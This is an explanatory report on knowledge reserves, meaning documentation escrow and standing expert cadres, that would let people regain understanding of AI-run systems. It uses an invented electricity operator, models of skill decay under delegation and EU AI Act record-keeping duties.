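# Knowledge reserves and standing expert cadres: keeping the ability to understand AI-run systems again

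## What is a knowledge reserve, and what is it meant to insure against?

A knowledge reserve is anything people deliberately keep so that they can regain an understanding they have lost, such as technical records, an archive, or a group of trained people. This report covers reserves for AI-run systems, meaning systems or sectors, like a power grid or a tax office, where AI makes most of the operating decisions. If such a system ran well for long enough, nobody would need to know how it worked, and the people who once knew would retire. A reserve is meant to insure against the risk that society later wants the knowledge back and has no quick way to get it.

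### The worry

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. It holds that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without people. A state that lives on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to look after wage earners. Once machines are more competitive at labour and decision-making, each firm and ministry has a reason to involve fewer people, and rivals displace those that hold back. The pressure also spreads from one domain to the next, since firms that profit from replacing people can spend the profit on shaping law and opinion. Economies, cultures and states could eventually become too complex for people to understand, and the loss of human influence could become effectively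 irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mostly about influence, which is different from understanding. An engineer can understand a power station perfectly and have no authority over it. The two are linked because people used to gain understanding by taking part in the work. Someone who has balanced a grid for twenty years knows how it behaves, and no employer had to fund that knowledge separately from the wage. When people no longer take part, the understanding needs its own budget, which is roughly the case for a reserve. The case is limited because a reserve doesn't change the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Theirs is also a position paper, which doesn't measure how fast any step in its argument is happening.

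Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose skills even to an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. If the AI decides better than people do, it becomes irrational for them to decide for themselves, so they stop, and skills such as critical thinking and decision-making wither. He compares the result to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone judged unable to. People could then take decisions back and get worse outcomes, or leave them with the AI and lose their autonomy. Krook assumes that AI capability will grow rapidly, and he mostly asserts, rather than shows, that the lost skills could not return. The legal comparison slightly weakens that claim, since a court can end a conservatorship when the person recovers capacity. His argument does establish that good performance by the AI does not protect people from losing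 the skill, and may cause the loss.

### How much of the work AI already does

Software has the most figures, nearly all from companies' own records. Anthropic told prospective investors that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the filing does not define a "contribution" and that Anthropic concedes no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. Nobody has measured the share across the industry. The closest figure in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated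 75% of Its New Code* (2026) comes from a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

These percentages show who writes the code, and an engineer who reviews a change carefully may understand it as well as if she had typed it. Another figure in the Anthropic filing is more worrying. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the average for 2024. Engineers are not working 45 times as many hours, so the attention each line gets must have fallen steeply. If a line used to get a minute of somebody's time, it would now get little more than a second. Volume is a crude measure, and plenty of that code may be trivial, but it is hard to see how people could know the whole as closely as they did.

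However, people at Anthropic still seem to make many of the decisions. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's own workforce study found that AI agents' working hours overtook employees' in March 2026, and that by August the agents employees directed interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Those agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve. This is heavy automation, but not clearly an AI-run system in the sense above. Software laboratories are also a poor guide to power grids or tax offices, where mistakes are more serious and change is slower.

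Anthropic treats human understanding as a condition of safety in at least one case. It does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of the most capable AI models fully autonomously and without meaningful human supervision or understanding, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

### An invented electricity operator

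An example with fixed numbers makes the definitions easier to keep in mind. The electricity operator below and all its figures are invented.

The operator serves one region. An AI does its dispatch, deciding minute by minute which power stations run and how hard. The AI also plans outages, choosing when lines and stations can go out of service for repair without overloading the rest. A few employees watch the screens and approve large changes. The operator would need 40 qualified people to run the grid by hand. Thirty would fill six control-room seats around the clock, at five people a seat, and ten would plan outages. Five people sharing the 168 hours of a week work about 34 hours each, which leaves little room for sickness or leave. The operator had these 40 people when it adopted the AI. Ten years later, some have retired or moved to other jobs, and those who remain have not dispatched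 a power station since then.

### What it means to understand a system

Comprehension here means people's ability to explain, predict and correct how a system behaves without relying on the system itself. For the invented operator, explaining means saying why the AI kept a gas plant idle last Tuesday evening. Predicting means saying beforehand what the AI will do if a particular line fails during a cold spell. Correcting means changing what the AI does, then checking that the change worked as intended and caused no new fault elsewhere.

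The most important clause is the one about not relying on the system. The operator's AI may give a fluent and accurate account of every decision, but if nobody can check it by other means, the staff are left with the AI's report of the grid, which is only as reliable as the AI. The clause allows other tools. Engineers have used simulation software for decades and still understand grids, and a separate AI might serve in the same way, though it would help little if it came from the same supplier and failed at the same time.

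A group can also understand a system that none of its members fully understands alone. No single person ever understood a whole grid, and there may never have been even a group that understood a whole modern economy. A loss of understanding therefore has to be measured against what people could do before. For engineered systems like a grid, that baseline is fairly clear: forty people together could run it.

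Discussions of AI and human control often run together three activities that need different skills and allow very different amounts of time.

People oversee a system while the AI is working. An employee sees a proposed change, judges whether it looks sensible, and approves or stops it. She can do this adequately without being able to produce the schedule herself, much as an editor can spot a bad sentence in a genre she couldn't write.

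People run the system by hand during an interruption, when the AI is unavailable, no longer trusted, or deliberately switched off. If the interruption is short, the crew only has to keep the power on until the AI returns. It can follow a cautious schedule, burn more fuel than the AI would have, and postpone repairs. Speed and practice matter more here than deep understanding, and a crew with good checklists could get through a weekend even if it understood little about why they work.

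Regaining understanding starts from a worse position. The people who understood the grid have gone, and the grid has changed around the AI, with equipment and operating margins that no human dispatcher ever used. A crew trained on the old grid would not know how to run it. Someone has to work out how the system behaves now and teach enough others to staff it, while the region still needs power. A knowledge reserve exists for this task. The other two tasks matter to it mainly because they can hide the problem. An operator may pass every oversight audit, and even get through a weekend drill, while losing its ability to explain the system.

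### Records, archives and people

Knowledge reserves come in three main kinds, and they differ in who is supposed to use them.

Documentation escrow means depositing technical records with a third party, who releases them when agreed conditions are met. The operator might place its network model, its operating limits and a log of the AI's past decisions with an independent body, which would hand them to the regulator if the AI's supplier went bankrupt or refused to cooperate. The records are meant for a competent engineer who lacks the facts about this particular system.

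A recovery archive is a durable store of general knowledge for people rebuilding after a collapse. It would explain what an electrical transformer is and how to make one, but would not document a particular grid operator's lines. Its readers may have no specialist training, and perhaps no electricity to read files on a disk. If a grid's operators no longer trust its AI but the country otherwise works, the archive offers them little that a university library does not.

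A standing cadre is a group of experts paid to stay able to understand and run a system that normally runs without them. The operator might keep some or all of its 40 experts on salary, practising in a simulator and occasionally taking over the real grid. The proposed Strategic Human Capacity Reserve is one such cadre. People cost far more than documents, but they can start work the same day and can teach.

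Most sensible designs would include some records and some experts, because engineers may be unable to interpret the records in time without the experts, and the experts need current records to keep up with changes to the grid.

The words "on purpose" in the definition matter too, because every sector that has recently automated has an accidental reserve of staff who learned the work before the machine took it over. This reserve needs no budget and is often very good, but nobody is responsible for refilling it. There is an early hint of how refilling might slow in Anthropic's workforce study, which found that the junior share of the company's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Total technical hiring grew over the same period, so the number of juniors hired may have fallen much less, or not at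 all, and one fast-growing company is thin evidence for anywhere else. In an earlier Anthropic staff study, some engineers said that junior colleagues brought them fewer questions because Claude answered them first. Those conversations were one way know-how passed between generations of engineers.

### The reserve as insurance

A knowledge reserve is like insurance because it costs money every year and helps only if something goes wrong. The premium is the yearly cost of storing and updating the records and paying for the cadre's wages and practice time. The insured event is an interruption that people cannot get through with the understanding they still have.

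The payout from a knowledge reserve is the time it saves people in regaining comprehension. If they would take $T_0$ without a reserve and $T_1$ with one, the reserve saves $T_0 - T_1$. Suppose the electricity operator would need 24 months to train 40 people from nothing, but 4 months if it had good records and a few experts able to teach. The reserve would then spare the region 20 months of having to choose between an AI it distrusts and a grid that nobody can run properly. If each such month harms the region by an amount $h$, the time saved is worth $h(T_0 - T_1)$.

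Both times change. In the first years after automation, $T_0$ is short because the operator can telephone its former dispatchers, so a reserve adds almost nothing. $T_0$ grows as the dispatchers age and the grid changes. In the extreme case, it becomes too long for recovery to be useful. This is irreversible incomprehension, a loss of comprehension that people could not repair in time even if they chose to try. Work on a formal model of irreversible dependence aims to identify when that point arrives. $T_1$ also grows if the records go stale and the cadre stops practising. A reserve can therefore help most long after automation, when it is also most likely to have deteriorated.

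A knowledge reserve differs from ordinary insurance in two ways. A fire insurer can cover a thousand houses with a modest fund because they rarely burn on the same night. But if five grid operators use the same AI, one fault may interrupt all five, and a shared cadre of 40 can run only one of them. The loss can also be harder to notice. A householder knows when the house has burned down, whereas an operator whose AI still performs well may have lost the ability to understand its system years ago, without any event to mark it. It is obvious when an AI is unavailable, but deciding whether to distrust one takes judgement, and the people who must decide are the ones whose ability to judge is in doubt.

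A reserve can also be useful in years when nobody has to draw on it. An operator that could not manage without its AI has no real power to switch it off, whatever its contract or the law says, and must accept the supplier's terms. Having 40 capable people would let it refuse. In Krook's scenario, where the AI is benevolent and never fails, this would be the reserve's only benefit. Taking decisions back would still lead to worse outcomes than leaving them with the AI, but the reserve would limit how much worse, so people would keep a realistic choice.

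## Can lost understanding become impossible to recover?

The electricity operator in the example could lose its ability to run the grid without anyone deciding that it should. Dispatchers used to learn by dispatching, but the AI now does that work. As the experts retire, their replacements approve the AI's plans instead of writing them. Some years later, nobody can teach a recruit to write a plan, because her senior colleagues only learned to approve them too. By then the AI dispatches far better than any of the staff, so whenever the operator considers taking the work back, it has a sound reason to leave the AI in charge. The staff then go another year without practice.

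Repeated decisions to delegate could make the loss permanent. An operator that has lost a skill can train people again, as it did the first time, but it is unlikely to if it has a new reason every year to do without them.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes a similar decline inside firms. Managers see plausible AI output and infer that the AI has replaced the skill behind it. They hire fewer beginners, apprenticeship shrinks, and the firm keeps up its output while losing the people who could diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Rohde synthesises existing findings, mostly about software, and adds no new data. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, extend the concern to whole professions, where individually efficient decisions to delegate could together leave too few people able to recover from failures and teach successors. They offer this as a hypothesis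 for long-term studies to test.

### A model in two equations

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn this mechanism into mathematics. Their first equation describes human skill $H$, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for full competence:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$D$ is the share of tasks that people hand to the AI. The first term is learning, at a basic rate $\alpha$. It is multiplied by $H+\varepsilon$ because skill builds on existing skill, by $1-H$ because people near mastery have less left to learn, and by $1-D$ because people learn only from tasks they still do themselves. The small constant $\varepsilon$, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, is the capacity to start again from nothing through education or training. The second term, with rate constant $\beta$, is forgetting, which speeds up as people hand over more work.

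The second equation describes delegation:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)D(1-D) + \delta D(1-D)\bar D$$

$K$ is the AI's capability, on the same scale as $H$. The constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly people react to the gap between the AI's capability and their own skill, and $\delta$ measures social pressure. $\bar D$ is how much everyone else delegates, which the simple version sets equal to $D$. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and also because others delegate, so they cut back only when their skill exceeds the AI's by a margin, $H > K + (\delta/\gamma)D$.

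For any $K$ below 1, the equations have two stable states. In the first, people keep full skill and delegate nothing ($H=1$, $D=0$). In the second, they have no skill and delegate everything ($H=0$, $D=1$). Which state a society reaches depends on its starting levels of skill and delegation, so two societies with the same AI can end up in opposite states. The second state is stable however good or bad the AI is. Once $K$ reaches 1, the first is no longer stable, and any society that delegates at all drifts into dependence.

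### The simulated threshold

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation between them. Final skill stayed above 0.80 as long as $K$ was below 0.80. It fell to 0.594 at $K = 0.85$, 0.162 at $K = 0.90$ and 0.045 at $K = 0.95$. The drop is steepest near 0.85, which they report as a critical threshold.

They place real systems on the scale by dividing a model's scores on knowledge, coding, medical and legal tests by an expert's scores. The result is 0.86 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, the latest model they cover. If the threshold and this measure were right, AI passed the danger point in 2023, though they concede that test scores may overstate real-world competence.

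They also simulated two ways of keeping people in practice, both at $K = 0.9$. In the first, the AI fails at random and everybody works unaided until it returns. Final skill is 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI. It rises to 0.16 if the AI is down 5% of the time, 0.208 at 12%, 0.278 at 20% and 0.346 at 25%, 2.7 times the figure for the reliable AI. Failures do no damage in the simulation, so more downtime always looks better.

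In the second, a rule reserves some of the work for people. Final skill without the rule is 0.159, slightly above the reliable-AI figure because these runs include failures 5% of the time. Reserving 10% of tasks raises it to 0.218, 20% to 0.305, 30% to 0.418 and 40% to 0.528. Park and colleagues stress that a 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule, but the simulated people still fell from about 0.8 to 0.305, well under the paper's 0.5 threshold for resilience. Only the 40% rule clears it. People at 0.305 are also still much worse than the AI and would hand over the rest of the work as soon as the rule lapsed, so in this model the rule has to be permanent.

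### How solid is the threshold?

In the equations, independence becomes unstable only at $K = 1$, and nothing special happens at 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness, which pushes some simulated people across the dividing line early. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people start with skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks, and the baseline values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are equal. By the condition above, they would start cutting back at once only if $K$ were below 0.7. In the supplement, people who start with skill 0.95 and delegate 2% stay near full skill at every $K$ below 1. Park and colleagues found thresholds between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied five parameters, but starting skill was not one of them.

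Park and colleagues say the evidence supports the model's rates of decay, while the two stable states and the threshold follow from the form of the equations. They ask readers to treat the threshold as a hypothesis. Even the decay rates have thin support. Park and colleagues fitted $\beta$ separately to studies of students, endoscopists, GPS users and airline pilots, using a single drop in performance from each, and they acknowledge that one adjustable number can always reproduce one drop.

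Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. They fitted their first equation to 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and obtained $\alpha = 0.013$ a year (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.038) and $\beta = 0.004$. The fit accounts for 94.6% of the variation with three parameters, but that count leaves out the starting level the equation needs for each country, and much of the variation in such scores lies between countries.

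The larger problem is that the test cannot detect a trap. Park and colleagues took internet adoption as given, so the fit did not use the delegation equation, which produces the two stable states. The data also include no country that gave up the internet and relearned what it had lost.

The timing also fits badly. With $\beta$ at 0.004, even complete delegation could lower the average by only about 8 points in four years. (This calculation and those below from the same equation are this report's own.) The average fell 17 points between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the 2025 average at 463, another 9 points lower, while the equation allows a drop of at most 6 over those three years. Something besides slow forgetting seems to be lowering scores. Chatbots could be part of it, but the results in Qazinform's *PISA 2025*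 are mixed. Students who avoided chatbots for schoolwork generally did better in science, but among students who used AI to learn, moderate users slightly outscored both rare and intensive users. Park and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish a cause.

### How long would recovery take?

Suppose the AI goes off and stays off. Delegation is zero, forgetting stops, and only the learning term is left. Integrating it from a standing start gives the time people need to reach skill $h$:

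$$T(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{h+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon(1-h)}$$

A useful target is $h = 0.9$, the lowest value at which people would match an AI with $K = 0.9$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is $0.91/(0.01 \times 0.1) = 910$, and its logarithm is about 6.81. Dividing by $0.013 \times 1.01$ gives roughly 519 years.

That learning rate is too low to describe people who have teachers. The 2022 average of 472 points corresponds to a skill of 0.6 on Park and colleagues' scale. At $\alpha = 0.013$, a child who started with no mathematics would need about 380 years to reach that level. Children actually take about ten years, which implies an $\alpha$ of around 0.5.

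| Learning rate $\alpha$ | Basis | Years to reach 0.9 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Years to reach 0.9 if $\varepsilon = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 a year | Fit to school scores | 519 | 322 |
| 0.5 a year | Children's actual progress at school | 13.5 | 8.4 |

School mathematics is only a loose guide to running a grid, and people trying to recover a lost field might lack the textbooks and trained teachers that children have, so their true rate could be well below 0.5. Still, the choice of $\alpha$ determines whether recovery takes centuries or about a decade, while $\varepsilon$ matters much less because it appears mostly inside a logarithm. Raising $\alpha$ tenfold shortens recovery by 90%, compared with 38% for the same increase in $\varepsilon$.

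Park and colleagues report inconsistent recovery times. They say that reaching half of full skill takes about 2,000 time units at $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but their sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same $\varepsilon$, and the formula gives 92 units for half skill. The figure of 2,000 equals $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which assumes people never learn faster than on their first day.

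They also claim that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. But in the school-score fit, forgetting is slow too, so ten years of complete delegation would reduce skill by only about 4%. Recovery would take centuries only if one combines the slow learning in one dataset with the fast forgetting in another.

Even if lost understanding could be recovered in about a decade, the loss could be irreversible in practice, because people who distrust the AI running their region's grid cannot wait 13 years for human dispatchers.

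### Do other models agree?

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how skill and delegation change together. If people in the model delegate a fixed share of their work, their skill settles at the same level wherever it started. With the default settings, someone who always delegates half the work ends up with a third of full skill, and recovers if she later delegates less. Skill can settle at either of two levels, depending on where it starts, only when people keep adjusting how much they delegate according to whether they or the AI perform better. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill and prolongs the period in which delegation appears to succeed.

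This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the two models share their main assumptions. Both multiply learning by existing skill, and both make delegation depend on the performance gap. Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as stylised and uncalibrated. They also test a version in which people learn something by studying the AI's output, and in that version skill stays above zero even in the low-skill state. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) likewise assumes that assisted work teaches a little. In Park and colleagues' equations, a delegated task teaches nothing, so their model may overstate how far skill falls in the trap. The decline may also be gradual. In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), long-run human capability falls steadily as dependence on AI rises.

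Economic models can also produce a tipping point. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, treat general knowledge as a common stock that people replenish as a by-product of working things out for themselves. Accurate AI advice reduces that effort. Above some level of accuracy, the stock can run down to nothing, even though each person still gets good advice. This happens only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) adds that two steady states require a strong dependence between general and private knowledge. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure either condition.

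No one seems to have published a critique of Park and colleagues' model, but one objection to Acemoglu and colleagues' economic model also applies to it. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that Acemoglu and colleagues assume identical cohorts with no overlap between generations, and argues that including older people would change the results on stability. Park and colleagues' simulation does include generations, replacing 2% of people at each step, but newcomers arrive with the population's average skill. In reality a few good teachers can lift a newcomer far above the average, but only while those teachers are still around.

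Another way to recover lost understanding depends on people noticing errors. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues in which people copy the AI's answer and relearn the task themselves if the copy fails. They can then override the AI, provided they can recognise a failed copy and can still learn. Collins and colleagues also study how reliance can weaken the ability to learn, which in Park and colleagues' terms would make $\alpha$ fall along with $H$.

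### What a reserve changes

In these terms, a knowledge reserve can change three quantities. Records and teaching materials raise $\varepsilon$, the capacity to start from nothing. Teachers and good simulators raise $\alpha$. A standing cadre raises the skill level at which recovery starts above zero. Park and colleagues similarly recommend training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships that keep $\varepsilon$ above about 0.10. At $\alpha = 0.5$, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.10 shortens recovery from 13.5 years to 8.4. Doubling $\alpha$ while leaving $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 would shorten it more, to 6.7 years, so people who can teach would probably help more than a larger stock of documents.

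The equations understate the value of a cadre because they use a single figure for delegation, when the grid can be fully delegated and the cadre not at all. The AI can run the whole grid while 40 dispatchers spend their working days in a simulator, keeping their skill high. Park and colleagues' simulation shows a weaker form of this effect. Skill falls less there than in the equations because some simulated people delegate little and stay competent.

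A reserve does not by itself end delegation. If the AI comes back while it is still better than people at the work, they will hand the work over again, and if it is better than the best human, no amount of skill would stop them. Acemoglu and colleagues face the same problem. The MIT Stone Center's summary of their paper describes a policy of a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to rebuild knowledge past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Huang and Vishnoi suggest a milder measure, an added cost on each delegated task, which affects people's choices in the same way as making the AI less capable.

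A reserve could shorten the moratorium, perhaps by years, but it would not affect whether anyone keeps the cap. At the electricity operator, someone with authority would have to set work aside for the newly trained dispatchers, even though the AI would do it better, and keep doing so after they had qualified.

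## What would documentation escrow for an AI-run system have to contain?

Records can help people relearn a system only if the records are complete and still accessible when the supplier no longer cooperates. Software buyers have handled a smaller version of this problem for decades with source code escrow, which is the obvious starting point for an AI-run system.

### How software escrow works

A company that licenses business software usually receives a program it can run but not repair, because the supplier keeps the source code, the form of the program that programmers read and edit. In an escrow agreement, the supplier (the depositor) gives the source code to an independent agent, who releases it to the customer (the beneficiary) if one of the agreed events occurs.

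*Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), gives public bodies a model clause that requires the escrow agent to release the deposit if the supplier goes bankrupt, breaches the contract, stops trading normally or fails to provide support for 60 days. The state then has a permanent, free licence to give the code to another support firm, which matters because few agencies could maintain it themselves. The documentation must be good enough for the agency or its contractor to maintain and improve the software without help from the supplier or anyone else.

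The agent can check a deposit at several levels of thoroughness. In the lightest check, the agent confirms that the files are readable and free of viruses, and that it holds any decryption keys. In a fuller check, it looks for build instructions and lists everything needed to recreate the supplier's development environment. In a compile test, it recreates that environment and turns the source code into a working program. It can then compare this program with the one the customer uses, and run it in the customer's own setting.

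Where the rebuild happens also matters, because a rebuild at the software owner's site can succeed by relying on something on the owner's machines that nobody deposited. In Escode's *Standard Build Verification*, the agent's consultants watch a rebuild at the owner's site, while in its *Independent Build Verification* the agent does the rebuild in a new environment. Codekeeper's *What is software verification* lists common faults, including build scripts that point to internal servers and documentation that relies on knowledge missing from the deposit.

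Incomplete deposits seem to be common. According to Iron Mountain's *Enterprise escrow best practices report*, over 76% of the deposits the company received for analysis were incomplete, and the developer had to supply more before the software would compile. The rate for all deposits could be a good deal lower, because Iron Mountain was selling the analysis and customers who pay for a check may already doubt the supplier. The report is also undated. But even at half the reported rate, more than a third of deposits would not compile as they stood. In Iron Mountain's cases the developer could still supply what was missing, but after a bankruptcy there may be nobody to ask.

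Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, doubted that customers needed escrow, partly because agents rarely release deposits and software has a short life. Escrow is a form of insurance, so the rarity of releases is a weak objection. It does mean that customers hardly ever have to rely on a deposit, so defects stay hidden unless somebody tests for them. The short life of software is a more serious objection for AI, since a supplier may retrain a model many times a year.

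### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act will require some suppliers to write and keep much of what a deposit would need. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops and sells it, must draw up technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. The European Union's *Annex IV* (2024) lists the contents, including the system's version, its relation to earlier versions, and its interactions with other hardware and software. The list also covers the architecture, the computing resources, and datasheets on where the training data came from and how the provider selected and labelled it. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* also mentions key design choices and assumptions.

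This documentation exists so that authorities can judge whether the system complies with the Act, which requires less information than running or repairing it. The European Commission's *Article 11* allows the Commission to amend the list, but only to keep it sufficient for that purpose.

*Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, however long people go on using it. The hypothetical electricity operator has been running its AI for ten years, so its supplier could lawfully discard the documents just as the former dispatchers are retiring, though a major redesign might restart the period. If a provider goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are up, each member state must have rules that keep the documents available to its authorities, but the operator gets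 no right to them. Unless that happens, providers keep their own records, and no independent agent has to try rebuilding the system from them.

Logs have less protection. Providers must keep them for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. An operator that began to distrust its AI in September might have no logs from the previous winter, when the grid was under most strain.

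These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

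Grid software is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that dispatches power stations probably qualifies as a safety component, since a mistake could black out a hospital. The supplier of a separate outage planner might argue that its product only saves money.

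The Omnibus also strengthens the original provider's duty to hand over knowledge when another company becomes the provider, for example by substantially modifying the system. The original provider must give the new one technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it technical access for testing. This is the part of the Act closest to escrow, but it works only if the original provider still exists and can answer questions.

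The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, requires exit strategies for technology suppliers that support critical functions. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority likewise expects banks to have exit plans for important outsourcing. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) distinguishes rules about whether a service survives disruption from rules, such as the AI Act, about whether a system is trustworthy. For an AI that a firm cannot replace, it recommends exit planning and, where feasible, a redesign that would let another supplier's model fit the same interface. A bank could carry out such a plan without its customers noticing, even if nobody understood the old AI or its replacement.

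### What the electricity operator would deposit

The operator would need much more than the Act requires. The table lists eight items and how a new team of engineers could use each one.

| Item | Use to a new team | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers the model learned in training | Running the AI and experimenting on it | Nothing in the technical documentation |
| Training data | Finding errors and gaps, retraining | A description of the data |
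| Code for training, testing and operation | Rebuilding the system | A description of the architecture |
| Hardware description | Finding machines that can run it | A description |
| Interfaces | Connecting the AI to meters and power stations, or safely disconnecting it | A description |
| Operating logs | Seeing what the AI did and in what conditions | At least six months of logs |
| Reasons for past decisions | Telling a deliberate choice from an error | Design choices only |
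| Manual procedures that the AI replaced | Running the grid without the AI, teaching recruits | Only the measures for human oversight |

The logs have to include the AI's inputs as well as its decisions, or nobody can replay those decisions. An AI that dispatches every minute makes 525,600 rounds of decisions a year, so the operator should also mark the unusual ones for a newcomer to study first.

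The reasons for an AI's decisions are hard to record because its own explanations would be no more reliable than the AI itself. It would be better to record facts that an engineer can check. If the AI left a gas plant idle one evening, for example, the entry might show the demand forecast, the transmission line that was already at its limit, and the cost of the best schedule the AI rejected. An engineer could then use ordinary simulation software to confirm that the grid could not have carried the plant's power. If an employee approved the decision, the entry should also give the employee's reasons.

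The manual procedures will go out of date unless someone keeps rewriting them as the grid changes. Only people who can still dispatch could do that, so this part of the deposit depends on a standing cadre.

The supplier may be unable to deposit the whole system. If it built the operator's AI around a general-purpose model rented from another company, it may never have had the weights. Shelby points out that a model reached through an external interface can also change version without notice. The separate documentation duties of general-purpose model makers are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, and the Omnibus requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the rented model's maker will give the high-risk system's provider. Neither rule requires anyone to deposit the weights. The operator would have to insist on a model whose weights the supplier can hand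 over, or accept a large gap in the deposit.

A complete deposit would also be valuable to a saboteur, because it would include a detailed model of the grid and of the AI's weaknesses. Mezrich criticized escrow agents' terms on confidentiality and liability even for ordinary business software. For a power grid, the agent should probably be a public body that already handles secret material.

### Why the weights are not enough

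The escrow would have to contain more than the AI's weights and code. Together these determine what the AI does with any input. A team that had them and suitable hardware could run the AI as before, but still might not be able to explain why the gas plant was idle.

Virginia's guidance tells agencies to insist on source code rather than object code, the version that machines execute. Programmers can read source code because other programmers wrote each part of it for a purpose. An AI model's weights are like object code that never had a source, because a training program adjusted them, often in their billions, until the model's outputs scored well. Engineers can read the training code to see how the AI learned, but they can tell little from it about what the AI learned. An escrow agent could therefore rebuild the system without error, and still nobody would understand it.

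The usual rebuild test needs changing for an AI-run system. If the escrow agent copies the deposited weights, they will match the originals and the test shows little. If it retrains the model from the deposited data, the new weights will usually differ slightly, so the agent would have to compare the two models' decisions on recorded cases instead.

The weights are useful mainly because they allow experiments. The team could give the AI last Tuesday's conditions, raise the line's limit by 10%, and see whether the gas plant starts. It could also vary fuel prices or the weather, and check the results against a separate grid simulator. These experiments do not depend on the AI's account of itself.

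Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, suggest keeping a simpler explanatory model alongside the working model. Its builders would state where it applies, compare its predictions with the working model's, and disclose where it is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues warn that agreement between the two models does not establish how the world works, which takes independent evidence. For the grid, a simple model might match the AI's choices on ordinary days but fail in a cold snap, so the deposit should include the record of disagreements along with the model.

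In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This could let the company rerun a retired model to investigate something it did. But the commitment doesn't extend past the company's lifetime, and a supplier's bankruptcy is one of the main events escrow is meant to cover. Giving a second copy to an outside agent would fix this, though the copy would still have all the limits of weights alone.

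### Renewal and payment

A deposit describes the system as it was on the day of the deposit. If the supplier retrains the operator's AI every month but makes deposits yearly, the latest deposit could be eleven versions old. If the most recent retraining introduced a fault, the deposit would predate it. The operator might want to go back to the deposited version, but the deposit would not help anyone explain what had gone wrong. The agent should also keep old versions, because a team investigating a past decision needs the version that made it.

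The safest rule would bar any new version from running the grid until the agent has received it. Thorough checks would be too slow for this rule. Virginia's clause gives the agent 30 days to verify each deposit, so with monthly retraining one check would finish about when the next version arrived. Internet domain registries use a faster, shallower check. The contract in Law Insider's *Recognition of Deposits* gives the agent 24 hours to verify each deposit's format and completeness and notify ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. The operator could combine an automatic check of every version with a full rebuild each quarter. The supplier should also renew the deposit when the grid changes but the AI does not, for example after the operator builds a new line.

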